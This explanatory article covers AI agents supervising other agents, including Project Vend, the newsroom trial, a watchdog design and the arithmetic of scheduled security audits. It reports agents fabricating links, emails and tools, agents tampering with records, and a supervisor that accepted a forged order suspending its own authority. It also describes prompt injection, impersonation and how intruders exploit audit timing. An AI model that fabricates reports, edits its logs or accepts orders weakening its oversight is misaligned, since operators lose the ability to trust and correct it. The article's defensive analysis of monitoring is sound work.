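# AI agents that monitor other AI agents: supervision, scheduled audits and what their reports are worth

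## What it means for one AI agent to monitor another

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools (mail, files, code, payments) over many steps without anyone approving each one. For example, a program that reads an inbox, decides which messages need an answer, and writes and sends the replies is an agent, but a chatbot that drafts an email for a person to send is not. The operator is the person or organisation that set the agents up and is responsible for what they do. A monitor is an agent or program whose task is to judge and report on another agent's conduct or the state of a system.

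For some purposes, a monitor can be a simple script with no AI model, such as one that compares yesterday's bank balance with today's. Cases where the monitor is also an agent are harder, because most of the operator's worries about the first agent then apply to the second.

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes monitoring as a way to catch a system's mistakes, its attempts at unauthorised actions, and any strategy that nobody sanctioned. The institute defines a system's monitorability as how well people can detect these things from its actions, outputs and other traces. It adds that many of the techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

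### Why operators turn to AI monitors

AI agents do too much for people to watch it all, although many operators would presumably prefer a human monitor. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines oversight as keeping agents' activity visible enough for the responsible humans to interpret it and step in. That works only while the reviewer can keep up with an agent's decisions and understand them, and both become harder as agents are added. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises the same doubt about human oversight of agents that work at superhuman speed and scale. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats this as a legal problem, because the human who must answer for the agents cannot keep what they do within his or her span of control.

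Monitoring AI agents can involve reviewing a very large amount of material. Investigators from METR, an AI safety research organisation, had AI help them read about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens (word fragments) long, when they looked into a 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents (Hall and Thompson, 2026, *How reliably can AI audit AI?*). Ordinary business use produces less, but the amount is growing. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that the share of agents' tools that act directly, by editing files, running code or moving money, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

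People also stop paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites overseers' reports that staying engaged is hard, and research in several fields that links long use of automated systems to weaker critical thinking. Hiring more reviewers would therefore help only partly.

AI monitors also cost money, though the cost can be reduced. The AI developer Anthropic runs classifiers that check its models' outputs for policy violations, which at first added 23% to its computing costs. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, Anthropic cut that to about 1% by running a light check on everything and using the expensive analysis only on what the light check flagged.

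### Two illustrations

Two arrangements show what is at stake. Both are illustrations, and neither describes a real deployment.

In one arrangement, a personal assistant agent reads its owner's mail, books travel and pays small invoices. Every 30 minutes, an operations agent reviews what the assistant has done since the last check and decides whether anything is wrong.

In the other, a company runs a hosting platform, meaning servers on which customers keep their websites and programs. Every six hours a security agent audits the platform. An audit is an inspection of a system's state or records at a set time, as opposed to continuous watching. The agent checks which accounts exist, who has administrator rights and which parts of the platform are open to the internet, and compares what it finds with what should be the case.

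Each check ends in a verdict of pass, fail or unable to assess. Omitting "unable to assess" is a mistake, because an agent forced to choose between pass and fail may report a pass for something it could not check. If the operations agent's access to the mailbox has expired, for example, it has no grounds for either verdict.

The assistant's half-hourly check resembles one that OpenAI uses. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes an AI reviewer that examines agents' recent conversations, reasoning and tool use. For OpenAI's frontier training runs and internal coding traffic, the reviewer works at the end of each turn, and the company is moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart. OpenAI has response teams to act on what the reviewer finds, while the owner of a personal assistant has to act on its findings alone.

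Nobody has settled how often a monitor should check. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST based on three workshops and a review of 87 papers, lists the timing of checks as an open question, along with who should monitor and how to balance automated checks against human-validated ones. The report sorts monitoring into six categories by the question it answers. The security agent's audit answers one of these questions, whether the system is secure against attack and misuse. The operations agent has to answer at least two, whether the assistant still works as intended and whether it follows the rules it operates under, so a bare "pass" from it is vaguer than one from the security agent.

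### Before the act, after the session, or at intervals

People use the word "monitoring" loosely. Rao and colleagues apply it to any measurement of a system in use. An Indian Express article on OpenAI's recent incidents uses it to mean watching what an agent does while it acts, rather than checking only the final result. The six-hourly security audit barely counts as monitoring under that narrower definition. It is clearer to distinguish three activities, because they protect against different things.

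One form of monitoring is approving an action before it happens. METR has described a basic version, summarised by The Indian Express, in which an AI system reviews each action an agent proposes. If it judges the action potentially harmful, it pauses the run and sends the case to a human. This can stop the first bad payment, but it requires a review for every step, so an operator may not want it for everything.

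Another way to monitor an agent is to review its session afterwards. Both OpenAI and Anthropic do this with their internal coding agents, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), which reports on an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and the organisation SaferAI. OpenAI's monitor covers around 99.9% of these agents' traffic, and the review arrives about 30 minutes later. At Anthropic, AI does most of the reading, and humans read roughly thirty summaries a week. At either company, the warning may come after colleagues have merged the code into the shared codebase. The advantage is that the reviewer sees the whole sequence of actions. Chetan Arora of Monash University, in an interview with The Indian Express, gives the example of an agent that meets a refusal and then tries another route. Each step may look routine,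 but the two together should raise an alarm.

Another form of monitoring is to inspect a system's state at intervals. A security agent can find that a customer database is open to the internet without knowing who opened it or what the activity log contains. The advantage is that the inspection does not rely on the account of the agent under suspicion. The weakness is that it can miss changes that are made and reversed between inspections. If audits run at midnight and 6 a.m., an intruder who creates an administrator account at 1 a.m. and deletes it at 5 a.m. may leave nothing for the second audit to find, unless that audit also covers records of past changes.

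Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* calls for checks before actions, during them and across steps, since no single control catches everything. It recommends the most robust checks where the stakes are high, where the agent has a wide range of tools and memory, and where the action can't be undone. By that standard, the personal assistant is a more serious case than its low-stakes scheduling and summarising suggest. It also has access to personal and financial data, and Partnership on AI classes both payments and sent messages as irreversible. A travel booking may be reversible, depending on the service that took it. A check every half hour can limit the damage to half an hour of bad payments, but it can't recover the payments already made.

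### Monitoring and managing

Overseeing an agent usually involves more than watching it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who work with coding agents, found that they did little monitoring in real time. Their oversight, as the study defines it, also included reviewing results, configuring agents in advance to prevent particular mistakes, and revising plans with the agents before the work began.

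The difference between managing and monitoring matters, though, when judging what a report is worth. A manager sets goals, assigns tasks and changes instructions, while a monitor judges conduct against goals and limits that someone else has set. The operations agent is a monitor as long as it checks the assistant and reports what it finds, even if it can pause the assistant in an emergency. Once it also decides which invoices the assistant should pay first, it is managing, and in its next report it will partly be judging its own instructions.

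Somebody still has to set the limits. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* treats this as a separate practice, authorisation, which ensures that each agent acts under a mandate from a principal (the party it acts for). Arora complains in The Indian Express that organisations roll out agents without writing the mandate down, so their monitors check against a vague idea of good behaviour. "Pays small invoices" is a fair example of the problem, because it leaves open what counts as small and whose invoices qualify. Until the operator settles both points, the operations agent has to guess, and two checks of the same payment could produce different results.

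### What assurance requires

Assurance is justified confidence in a stated claim about a system, based on evidence that would have looked different if the claim were false. Suppose the claim is that the assistant paid only suppliers on its owner's list today. If the operations agent reads the bank's payment record and reliably spots any payee who isn't on the list, a pass is good evidence. If it reads only the assistant's own summary of the day, it may well return a pass even if the claim is false, and a hundred such passes are little better evidence than one.

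For a monitor's reports to give assurance, all of the following have to hold:

1. The monitor sees the relevant events.
2. It looks in time.
3. It recognises a fault when one is in front of it.
4. Its report gets to someone, or to a system that can respond.
5. That person or system acts.
6. The monitor's errors are not the errors of the agent it monitors.
7. Something checks the monitor.

A fault leads to action only if all five steps from seeing it to acting on it succeed, which makes the process less reliable than it seems. Suppose, for illustration, that each step succeeds 90% of the time when the ones before it have. Then about 59% of faults (0.9⁵) lead to action. To reach 95%, each step would have to succeed about 99% of the time.

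METR's account of how its per-action monitor might fail fits the chain fairly well. As The Indian Express reports it, the monitor may never receive the action, the action may fall outside the monitor's criteria or evade detection, and the human reviewer may wrongly clear it. The list doesn't include lateness or lost reports, presumably because the monitor checks each action before it happens, and the action can wait for an answer. The operations agent and the security agent check at intervals and send messages, so they can also fail in these two ways.

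It is difficult for a monitor even to see the relevant events. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a bank that uses agents to sign up new clients. Logging every model call, reasoning step and tool use would be impractically expensive, and the data is held by several companies that do not share it. Agents can also falsify logs. Arora calls it a real weak point when the monitor reads records that the monitored agent can edit, and some of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their records.

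Arora expects current monitoring systems to miss slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic, coordination that is visible only at the level of the group, and agents' use of permitted tools for unintended purposes. Changing an agent's model also causes difficulty, according to Help Net Security, because the new model behaves differently from its first day, while the monitor keeps applying rules made for the old one until someone updates them.

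The verdicts a monitor delivers affect what its operator can learn. If it reports only failures, a day without reports can mean either that the assistant behaved well or that the monitor stopped working.

Someone has to act on what a monitor finds, because monitoring identifies problems without itself preventing them, as *Law at the Speed of AI* notes. The people who respond can burn out. In computer security, analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and Srikumar and Nguyen cite a burnout figure of 71% among staff of security operations centres. Responsibility for acting can also be undocumented. Help Net Security reports that the Oxford and SaferAI researchers found in AI developers' public documents a named role that can approve temporary use of a model before an audit is finished, but no named role that can withdraw it. Even an operator who acts promptly may lack a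 working remedy. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that emergency kill-switches and rollbacks might not be effective against agents.

The condition about shared errors is easy to overlook because a monitor can meet all the others on ordinary days and still fail this one. If the assistant mistakes a forged invoice for a real one, an operations agent that runs on the same model and reads the same invoice may well make the same mistake and tell the operator that the payment passed. Reading the assistant's own explanation makes this worse. Help Net Security reports that human code reviewers who see an agent's write-up tend to go along with its stated intent, and there is no obvious reason to expect AI reviewers to behave differently.

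Finally, *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that an AI monitor is exposed to the same risks as the agents it monitors. Something therefore has to check the monitor too. In a monitoring hierarchy, monitors have monitors of their own, with the operator at the top. OpenAI's system partly works this way. NDTV Profit reports that the company sends a random 5% of the activity cleared by its first automated screen for further review, which can show what the screen missed, although frontier training runs and internal coding traffic skip that screen and go straight to the AI reviewer. The owner of a personal assistant has no second layer unless he builds one or checks the operations agent's work himself.

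## An operations agent supervising a personal assistant

Personal assistants with access to mail and money are already consumer products. One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* describes Meta's Muse, OpenAI's dots and several competitors, which connect to their owners' email and financial records and act on them even when the owner isn't looking. Anyone who uses an operations agent to supervise such an assistant has to decide what the operations agent can see, what it can do when something is wrong, and whose orders it follows.

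### What the operations agent can see

The easiest option is for the operations agent to read the assistant's own status messages, such as "Invoice paid", but these are only as reliable as the assistant. *Safety Report August 2025* (Andon Labs, 2025), from a startup that puts AI agents in charge of office vending machines, describes agents making false claims to employees. One employee asked an agent for its latest monthly safety inspection document, which did not exist. The agent posted an invented link and summary and claimed to have emailed the PDF, although it had written in its reasoning that it couldn't send email. Asking more questions may not help. Another agent claimed to have a tool that filled Amazon shopping carts, and when an employee asked for details, it invented an internal name and a list of inputs for the tool.

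A monitor with the full transcript of the agent's messages, reasoning and tool calls could have caught the invented email. To save costs, however, Andon's oversight agents read only short, overlapping windows of messages, and the company admits that they often cannot verify whether an agent is telling the truth. Andon therefore also has a reasoning model periodically review the exported history in large chunks. Even a monitor that receives everything may lose some of it. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (2025), which tests a monitor called SupervisorAgent, warns that when a single tool result ran past 200,000 characters, SupervisorAgent risked inventing or omitting critical details as it summarised.

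A monitor that reads more is also more exposed to prompt injection, in which emails or web pages contain instructions planted to hijack an agent. If the monitor reads the same email as the agent, it may follow the same instructions. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google limits this risk in its browser with a separate "critic" model that approves or rejects each action a browsing agent proposes. The critic receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, so a malicious page can't reach it directly, but it also has less context to judge from.

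The operations agent can also check the effects of the assistant's actions in records such as the sent-mail folder and the bank's payment record. The bank's record is the best evidence that a payment happened, but it doesn't show why the assistant paid. The operations agent may still need the transcript to find the cause of a mistake.

### Running, finished and right

An operations agent that reports "the assistant is fine" could mean that the assistant is running, that it finished its task, or that it did the right thing. The first two can be true when the third is false. Suppose a plumber's invoice for $180 arrives by email, but the account number in the email is not the plumber's. The assistant copies the number, sends the money and reports "Invoice paid".

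Ordinary software can establish that the assistant is running, for example with a heartbeat, a regular signal that a process sends while it runs. *Wactorz* (2026), a framework whose agents run AI-written code, has a component that tracks heartbeats and errors and restarts failing agents. None of this requires judging what the agents have done.

The assistant also finished. The bank's record shows that $180 left the owner's account with the invoice number as its reference.

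It is harder for the operations agent to establish whether the assistant did the right thing. The assistant followed the invoice carefully and copied the account number correctly, so checking the email and the transcript won't reveal the mistake. The operations agent needs to compare the number with a separate record, such as a list of suppliers' account numbers that the owner keeps and the assistant cannot edit.

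| What the operations agent reads | Is the assistant running? | Did it finish? | Did it do the right thing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status message | Yes, when it sent the message | Unable to assess | Unable to assess |
| Full transcript | Yes, at the last entry | Yes, if the transcript includes the bank's confirmation | Unable to assess: the account number matches the email |
| Bank record | Unable to assess its current state | Yes | Unable to assess |
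| Bank record and the owner's supplier list | Unable to assess its current state | Yes | No: the account is not the plumber's |

Some supervision tools would never examine this payment closely. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that SupervisorAgent limits its overhead with a simple filter that flags explicit errors, repetitive behaviour and overlong results. A payment that goes smoothly to the wrong account would not trigger that filter.

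Other tasks have nothing as clear-cut as an account number to check. If the assistant books a flight with a tight connection to save $40, the operations agent can't tell whether that was right unless the owner has said how much he values his time. Anthropic had a similar problem when it built an evaluator agent to grade another agent's designs and code. To get reliable grades, it first had to turn subjective judgements into criteria the evaluator could apply.

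### What it can do about a problem

The mildest power a supervising agent can have is to give advice. In *AlphaLab* (2026), a system in which AI agents run research experiments, the error rate in one series passed 45% over the first 15 experiments. A supervising agent found that the worker agents' code expected inputs in a different form from the one the test program used. It added a note to their shared instructions, and the error rate fell below 10% within three experiments. That is a small number of experiments, but the result is plausible because the fault had a single cause and produced visible errors. In another series, the supervisor repaired the test program only after the affected experiments had used up their budget.

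*AgentTether* (2026) describes a supervisor that compares an agent's current action with what the user intended, treats destructive actions most strictly and picks the least disruptive response. It checks the agent's text before accepting it, but checks a tool call after the tool has run. Its advice would therefore come too late to stop a bank transfer for the plumber's invoice, but it could still stop the assistant from making the same mistake with the next invoice.

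A veto can stop the payment itself. When Chrome's critic rejects an action, it gives the browsing agent feedback for revising its plan, and the agent can return control to the user after repeated failures. Chrome is also designed to ask the user to approve or complete purchases and payments. Parker doesn't report how often the critic catches hijacked actions. The owner may not have needed an AI judgement for the invoice, because a rule holding every payment to an unlisted account until he confirmed it would have been enough.

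An operations agent might also restart the assistant, which makes sense after a crash. *Wactorz* restarts only the agent that crashed and reloads its saved state. After repeated crashes it waits longer between attempts, up to an hour, on the assumption that whatever is down will usually come back. If an agent's code won't compile, restarting won't help, so the system reports the problem to the user.

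But restarting an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. The survey discusses how an agent's restored state can fail to match the effects it has already had through external tools. If the assistant crashes after sending the $180 but before recording the payment, it may restart, find an unpaid invoice and pay again. One proposed remedy is a log of external effects, which the system checks when a restored agent repeats a call. An operations agent should at least check the bank record before restarting an assistant that handles payments.

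Revoking the assistant's access to the bank is more drastic than sending it a message, but it doesn't depend on the assistant reading its messages. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 interview, Andon's founders describe a supervising agent that told another agent not to buy an item. The other agent was already checking out and didn't read the message until it had completed the purchase. Suspending its permission to pay might have stopped the purchase.

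Finally, the operations agent can call the operator. This is probably the right response to anything expensive or ambiguous, but the agent needs a plan for when the operator doesn't answer. In one of Andon Labs' deployments, customers asked for refunds that only staff could issue, and staff didn't respond for more than half an hour. The supervising agent began writing about a "nuclear" payment crisis and created many practically meaningless notes and tasks. An instruction to keep payments on hold and wait would have been more useful.

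### Whose orders it follows

If everyone who can write to the assistant can also give orders to the operations agent, an attacker just has to persuade two agents instead of one. Andon Labs ran into this kind of problem when its agents could see only people's display names on the workplace chat service Slack. Some users created a profile identical to an Andon employee's and convinced an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. A human still had to approve the final purchase, so nobody received a MacBook.

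The assistant's owner should be able to change the operations agent's instructions through a channel that other people can't use. The operations agent should treat everything else, including emails, documents and messages from the assistant, as information to check. In particular, the assistant shouldn't be able to pass on an order that reduces its own supervision. The supervising agent in the next case accepted such an order.

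### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the best documented case of one agent supervising another. In the first phase of the experiment, an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and lost money, partly because staff talked it into discounts and free items. For the second phase, which the report covers, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs gave Claudius newer models and better tools, and made another agent, called Seymour Cash, its manager with the title of CEO.

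Seymour could set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report to it in a Slack channel for the two agents. Seymour's rules required its approval for all financial decisions and prohibited prices with a margin under 50%. Seymour was therefore a manager as well as a monitor, so when it congratulated Claudius on reaching 208% of a revenue target, it was grading performance under its own management.

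The numbers improved on the problems Seymour was there to fix. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away fell by half. Seymour also refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers.

But it approved such requests about eight times as often as it refused them, which implies more than 800 approvals and an approval rate of around 89%. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which gave up all the revenue from a sale rather than part of it, as a discount does. The net effect is unclear because Anthropic doesn't report the dollar value of each category, but Anthropic suggests that the shop may have started making money despite its CEO. An operator who tracked only discounts and giveaways would have concluded that the supervision was working well.

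Seymour often gave way to Claudius. According to Latent Space, Andon's founders had told Seymour to put profit first, and it was strict initially. Then Claudius would explain that a customer was in a difficult situation, and after some back and forth Seymour would agree to an exception. One founder, Lukas Petersson, suspects that long conversations between the agents filled up their working memory and drew them back to the helpful-assistant behaviour they were trained for, but this is unconfirmed. A simpler explanation may be that Seymour was supervising from status messages and seems to have relied heavily on Claudius's account of each case.

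The two agents also had the same blind spots, which Anthropic attributes to their shared underlying model. An engineer proposed that the shop agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Claudius saw no problem, and Seymour called the idea brilliant. Seymour cancelled the plan after a human colleague pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. On some nights the agents talked until morning about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic eventually stopped this with firmer instructions. A limit on the length of such exchanges might also have worked. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, for example, allows its supervisor at most two pieces of guidance per sub-task, to prevent endless rounds of correction.

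Anthropic concluded that the CEO wasn't much help and may have been a hindrance. It gave far more credit to procedures, such as a new requirement that Claudius use its research tools to check the price and delivery time of any new product a customer requested before making an offer. Prices and quoted waits increased but became more realistic. A separate agent for custom merchandise also did well, which Anthropic attributed partly to a clear division of roles.

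The shop's finances did improve. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes a chart with heavy losses in April and May 2025 and consistent weekly profits from October. It's unclear from the experiment how much each change contributed, because Anthropic kept altering the setup, the models got better, and staff grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals, which could account for part of the fall in discounts. Anthropic's comparison of the procedures with the supervisor is therefore a judgement, not a measurement, but it is still fairly good evidence against assuming that a second agent will restrain the first.

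The equivalent of Anthropic's procedure would be requiring the personal assistant to look up the payee in the owner's supplier list before every payment. The operations agent would then check that the assistant had done so, which is easier than deciding whether a payment looks reasonable.

### The newsroom trial

In November 2025, Wall Street Journal reporters tested the same system in a trial run by Joanna Stern, who describes it in an article carried by To Vima. Claudius worked without a supervisor at first. Once nearly 70 journalists had joined its Slack channel, they persuaded it to set all prices to zero and give away a PlayStation 5, and it was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

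After a week, Anthropic installed a second version with a better model and Seymour in charge. Seymour ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius rejected price cuts and special requests. Anthropic introduced the new model and the supervisor at the same time, so it's hard to tell which caused the improvement.

Then the reporter Katherine Long showed Claudius a forged document describing the business as a public-benefit corporation with a mission to bring fun to the newsroom. She added fake minutes of a meeting at which the board had supposedly suspended Seymour's "approval authorities" and temporarily stopped all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, which accepted it after the two discussed it, and everything was free again.

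Anthropic and Andon told Stern that Claudius may have lost track of its goals because its context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once, had filled up. Anthropic also said that this model had fewer safeguards than the ones it offers to customers. Both explanations may be true, but the chain of command was also flawed. The order to suspend Seymour, the supervisor, came through the agent it was supervising, and Seymour accepted the order without checking with the people who had installed it. *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that AI agents tend to agree with what people tell them even when it is wrong. Better memory alone wouldn't fix that. Accepting changes to Seymour's authority only from an account that Andon controlled would have stopped this particular forgery.

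### A watchdog specified in detail

Project Vend gave its supervisor broad authority and left most of the details to the model. CleverThis' *System Watchdog* describes a much more specific design. The watchdog is part of CleverAgents, a system in which AI agents plan, write, test and review software. Sixteen of these agents are supervisors, and the watchdog monitors the rest.

The watchdog runs in cycles with a five-minute pause between them. The documentation lists twelve audits, one of which runs only every sixth cycle, or about every half hour. Some examine results. The most important audit checks whether the last ten changes to the main version of the code passed the automated tests, and whether anyone added code without review. Others look for approved changes that nobody has merged within six hours, or for tasks whose labels don't match their real state.

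The watchdog also reads the other agents' conversations. It treats a supervisor as stuck if its last three or more tool calls were all sleep commands, all returned errors, or were all the same call. This is more informative than a heartbeat, because an agent can be running without making progress. Every cycle, the watchdog scans the last three messages in the three most recently active sessions for serious violations, such as forcing a change past the tests. The half-hourly audit covers all sixteen supervisors and goes back ten messages.

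A busy agent can easily write more than ten messages in half an hour, so a violation could drop out of view before the watchdog looks. Auditing the code itself provides some protection because a forced change would still be there to find, which is a good reason to check an agent's effects as well as its transcripts.

The design also sets out how the watchdog responds to findings of different severity. For a critical finding, it files an immediate bug report, dispatches a temporary agent to fix the problem, or does both. For a high-severity finding, it files a report or raises an alert. It reports medium findings only if they persist for three cycles, and it just keeps track of low ones. The watchdog may correct labels and links between tasks, but it may not merge code or rewrite other agents' instructions. These limits are sensible, although the temporary agents it dispatches have their own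 powers, which the documentation doesn't list.

Most of the audits check whether agents are running, whether work is finished, and whether everyone followed the rules. The watchdog's best evidence that the code is right is that it passes its tests, but software can pass them without doing what the customer wanted.

The documentation shows what CleverThis intended but contains no results, so it's impossible to say how many real problems the watchdog finds or how often it raises false alarms. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* warns against treating an intended control point as evidence of a deployed one, and gives the example of a system whose developers tested its interception logic only on recordings of past failures.

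### Newer trials

Supervision at Andon's shops had changed by the time of the 2026 interview. According to Latent Space, Seymour now runs new projects, such as a mystery box, while Claudius handles daily requests. Andon's other founder, Axel Backlund, says Claudius has become better at not quoting prices that are too low, so it needs less restraint from a CEO. A better model thus solved much of the problem the supervisor was supposed to solve. Backlund also says Andon has explored different arrangements too little and is probably missing some things in the agents' logs. This is an informal account from the people who built the system, and there are no figures on how often Seymour now refuses.

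It's also unclear how much human design these arrangements need. One Useful Thing argues that AI systems can learn to organise work without elaborate structures built by people. Lattimer and colleagues report that structure still matters a great deal. On 23 hard mathematics problems, independent agents solved 35%, a team of four solved 57%, and a phased organisation using the same model solved 78%. The phased version explored alternative ideas and had a team check each promising answer. The gain therefore reflects both better searching and better checking, on a task that didn't require agents to please a customer or evaluate a forged document.

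## Security audits on a fixed schedule

The security agent in the earlier illustration audits a hosting platform every six hours and does nothing in between. The value of its audits depends on how good each one is and on what can happen to the platform before the next one.

### What happens in one run

A timer starts the agent, which reads the platform's settings, account list and any logs it can access, compares them with a standard, gives a verdict and stops. The standard may be a written list, such as the names of the three people who should be administrators, or the model's own idea of a secure platform. A list gives more consistent results, but it covers only what somebody thought to write down.

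GitHub's *Agent of the Day* (2026), a series of posts about the company's own scheduled agents, describes the Architecture Guardian, which works from fixed rules. It checks the structure of code, not its security, but it follows the same steps. At around 14:00 UTC every weekday, an ordinary script finds the files that changed in the last 24 hours and measures them. A small AI model then sorts the measurements by severity. For example, more than 500 lines in a file is a warning, and more than 1,000 is a "blocker". The agent opens a ticket only if it finds a violation that doesn't already have an open one. One clean run in May 2026 took 3.8 minutes.

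If the schedule works as GitHub describes it, Friday's run stops at Friday afternoon and Monday's goes back only to Sunday afternoon, so neither covers changes made in between. If someone makes a file too long on Saturday, the agent won't measure it until somebody changes it again. An audit that looks only at recent changes should go back to the last completed run.

GitHub's nightly security agent relies much more on the model's judgement. It searches setup scripts, which often run with elevated permissions, for backdoors, leaked secrets, destructive commands and signs of tampering with third-party software. On 31 May 2026 it spent about six minutes retrieving a history of 12,465 saved changes and scanning 717 files. It picked out twelve suspicious items, dismissed all of them and filed no ticket. It logged its reasons, for example that the commands for deleting files only affected the workspace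 or cleaned up credentials.

Logged reasons are useful because a person can check them, although GitHub doesn't mention anyone checking these against the code. The company is running an experiment that compares the false positives from two methods of analysis. This should show which method wastes less of the engineers' time, but it can't show how many backdoors either misses.

Cai (2026), in *The Nightly Build*, describes a smaller arrangement, in which one person's agent audits its own system overnight. One audit found that other users of the machine could edit the configuration file of OpenClaw, the software that runs the agent, and so change its rules on access and tools. Cai fixed this within two hours of waking up. The audit also produced two warnings, which Cai accepted as low risks in this setup. One concerned a kind of server that Cai doesn't use, and will need reviewing if Cai starts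 using one.

Some of Cai's nightly jobs later reported failures even though the underlying command had run and produced its output. The agent wrapped around the command had gone wrong afterwards. Cai now checks whether the command wrote its output file before treating a job as broken. This is a good reason to leave fixed checks to ordinary software and use the model to interpret the results. GitHub estimates that its security agent used about half of its turns to gather data, which a script could do instead.

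### How long a lasting fault survives

Suppose a customer database becomes open to the internet and stays open until an audit flags it. Let T be the time between audits and d the detection rate, the share of real faults that an audit flags. Assume the fault is equally likely to begin at any moment, an audit takes no time, and every audit has the same chance of catching the fault, whatever earlier audits found.

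On average, the fault begins halfway between two audits, so the next audit is T/2 away. If each audit catches the fault with probability d, it takes 1/d audits on average to catch it. The wait for the first of these is already in the sum, and each of the remaining 1/d − 1 adds another T. The average delay is therefore:

T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2)

If audits run every six hours and each has a 0.8 chance of detecting a fault, a fault goes undetected for an average of 4.5 hours. This includes an average wait of 3 hours for the first audit and another 1.5 hours because some audits miss the fault. About 4% of faults remain undetected after two audits, and 0.8% after three.

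An operator can also use the formula to decide what to improve. A perfect auditor on the same schedule would cut the average delay to 3 hours, while running the existing auditor every three hours would cut it to 2.25. More frequent audits are better here, and probably easier. With a detection rate of 0.3, the average delay on the original schedule is 17 hours. Doubling the detection rate would cut that to 7 hours, but doubling the frequency would cut it only to 8.5.

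All of these figures measure the delay only until the agent flags the fault. Cai's configuration file stayed editable until Cai woke up and read the report, and an operator who sleeps for eight hours can easily add more delay than a mediocre auditor does.

### Faults that disappear between audits

Now suppose the database is open for only 30 minutes. If audits run every six hours, the chance that one falls within those 30 minutes is 0.5/6, or about 8%. The audit also has to recognise the fault, so the chance of catching it is 0.8 × 0.5/6, or about 7%. If the same thing happens ten times at unrelated moments, the agent has about a 50% chance of missing every occurrence.

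Reading logs can solve most of this problem. If a log records that the database was opened and keeps the entry until the next audit, the agent can still find a short exposure after it has ended. The chance of catching it rises to 80%, provided the agent reads logs as well as it reads settings and the intruder can't edit the log.

GitHub's security agent retrieves the full history of the code, so it can find a backdoor that someone added at noon and removed at six, if it looks for it. GitHub's other agent, the Architecture Guardian, uses the history to decide which files to measure, but it apparently measures them as they are when it runs, so a file that was too long in the morning and is short enough by the afternoon will pass. Missing a temporary problem hardly matters for untidy code, but it would be a serious weakness in a check for intruders.

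### When repeating the audit doesn't help

The delay formula assumes that each audit is a fresh chance to find the fault, which is often false. An agent without permission to read the backup settings won't find an exposed backup however many times it runs, and an agent that doesn't know a particular method of attack will keep missing the faults that method exploits.

Two agents can each catch 80% of faults in their first audit but perform very differently over time. If one has an 80% chance of catching each fault in each audit, it has missed only about 0.2% of them after four audits, or one day. If the other always recognises 80% of the kinds of fault that occur and never recognises the rest, it has still missed 20% after a year. The second agent has no meaningful average delay, of 4.5 hours or any other length, because some faults last until somebody else finds them. The detection rate from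 a single round of tests can't distinguish these agents. The operator would have to leave the same faults in place over several audits and see whether later runs find what the first one missed.

Real auditors are probably somewhere in between. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so a later audit may catch something an earlier one missed, but memory of earlier runs can remove that advantage. GitHub's security agent keeps a cache of observations from earlier runs. One entry concerns an installer that uses a checksum to test whether a download has been altered, but skips the test if the checksum file is missing. The agent had rated this as low severity, and on 31 May it treated it as a known issue. If the original rating was wrong, an audit that reads it from the cache may repeat the mistake every night.

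Human inspectors have a similar problem. Jin and Lee, in *A Tale of Repetition*, studied restaurant inspections in Florida from 2003 to 2010 and found that inspectors new to a restaurant tended to report 27% more violations than returning inspectors. They attribute the gap partly to restaurants adapting to what a particular inspector cares about, and partly to inspectors paying more attention on a first visit. A software agent doesn't get bored, but anyone trying to evade it can still learn what it checks for. An occasional audit by a different model, with different instructions and no access to the cache, would be a reasonable precaution.

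### Fixed and random times

If the security agent always runs at midnight, 6 a.m., noon and 6 p.m., an intruder who knows this can start just after midnight and have almost six hours before the next audit. Completely random timing makes the audits unpredictable, but it raises the average wait between a fault and the next audit from three hours to six, even if there is still one audit every six hours on average. An audit is then equally likely to start in any minute, no matter when the last one ran, so the gaps vary in length and a fault is more likely to begin in a long gap than in a short one. About one fault in seven waits more than 12 hours.

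A better compromise is to divide the day into six-hour windows and run one audit at a random moment in each. Half the time, a fault begins before the current window's audit, and the average wait is two hours. Otherwise the wait averages five hours, two until the window ends and three more until the next audit. The overall average is 3.5 hours, only half an hour longer than with fixed times.

The next table gives the average wait for an audit in hours. The two intruders choose the starting moment that suits them best.

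| Timing | Fault at a random moment | Intruder who knows the rule but can't see the audits | Intruder who also sees each audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, every six hours | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Completely random | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| One random moment per six-hour window | 3.5 | 3.75 | Up to 9 |

An auditor with a detection rate of 0.8 adds between 1.35 and 1.5 hours to each figure. Running each audit at a random moment in its window clearly works best against an intruder who can't see the audits, but worst against one who can. An intruder who sees an audit run at 12:05 a.m. knows that the next one can't start before 6 a.m. and will start at 9 a.m. on average.

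### What inspection games add

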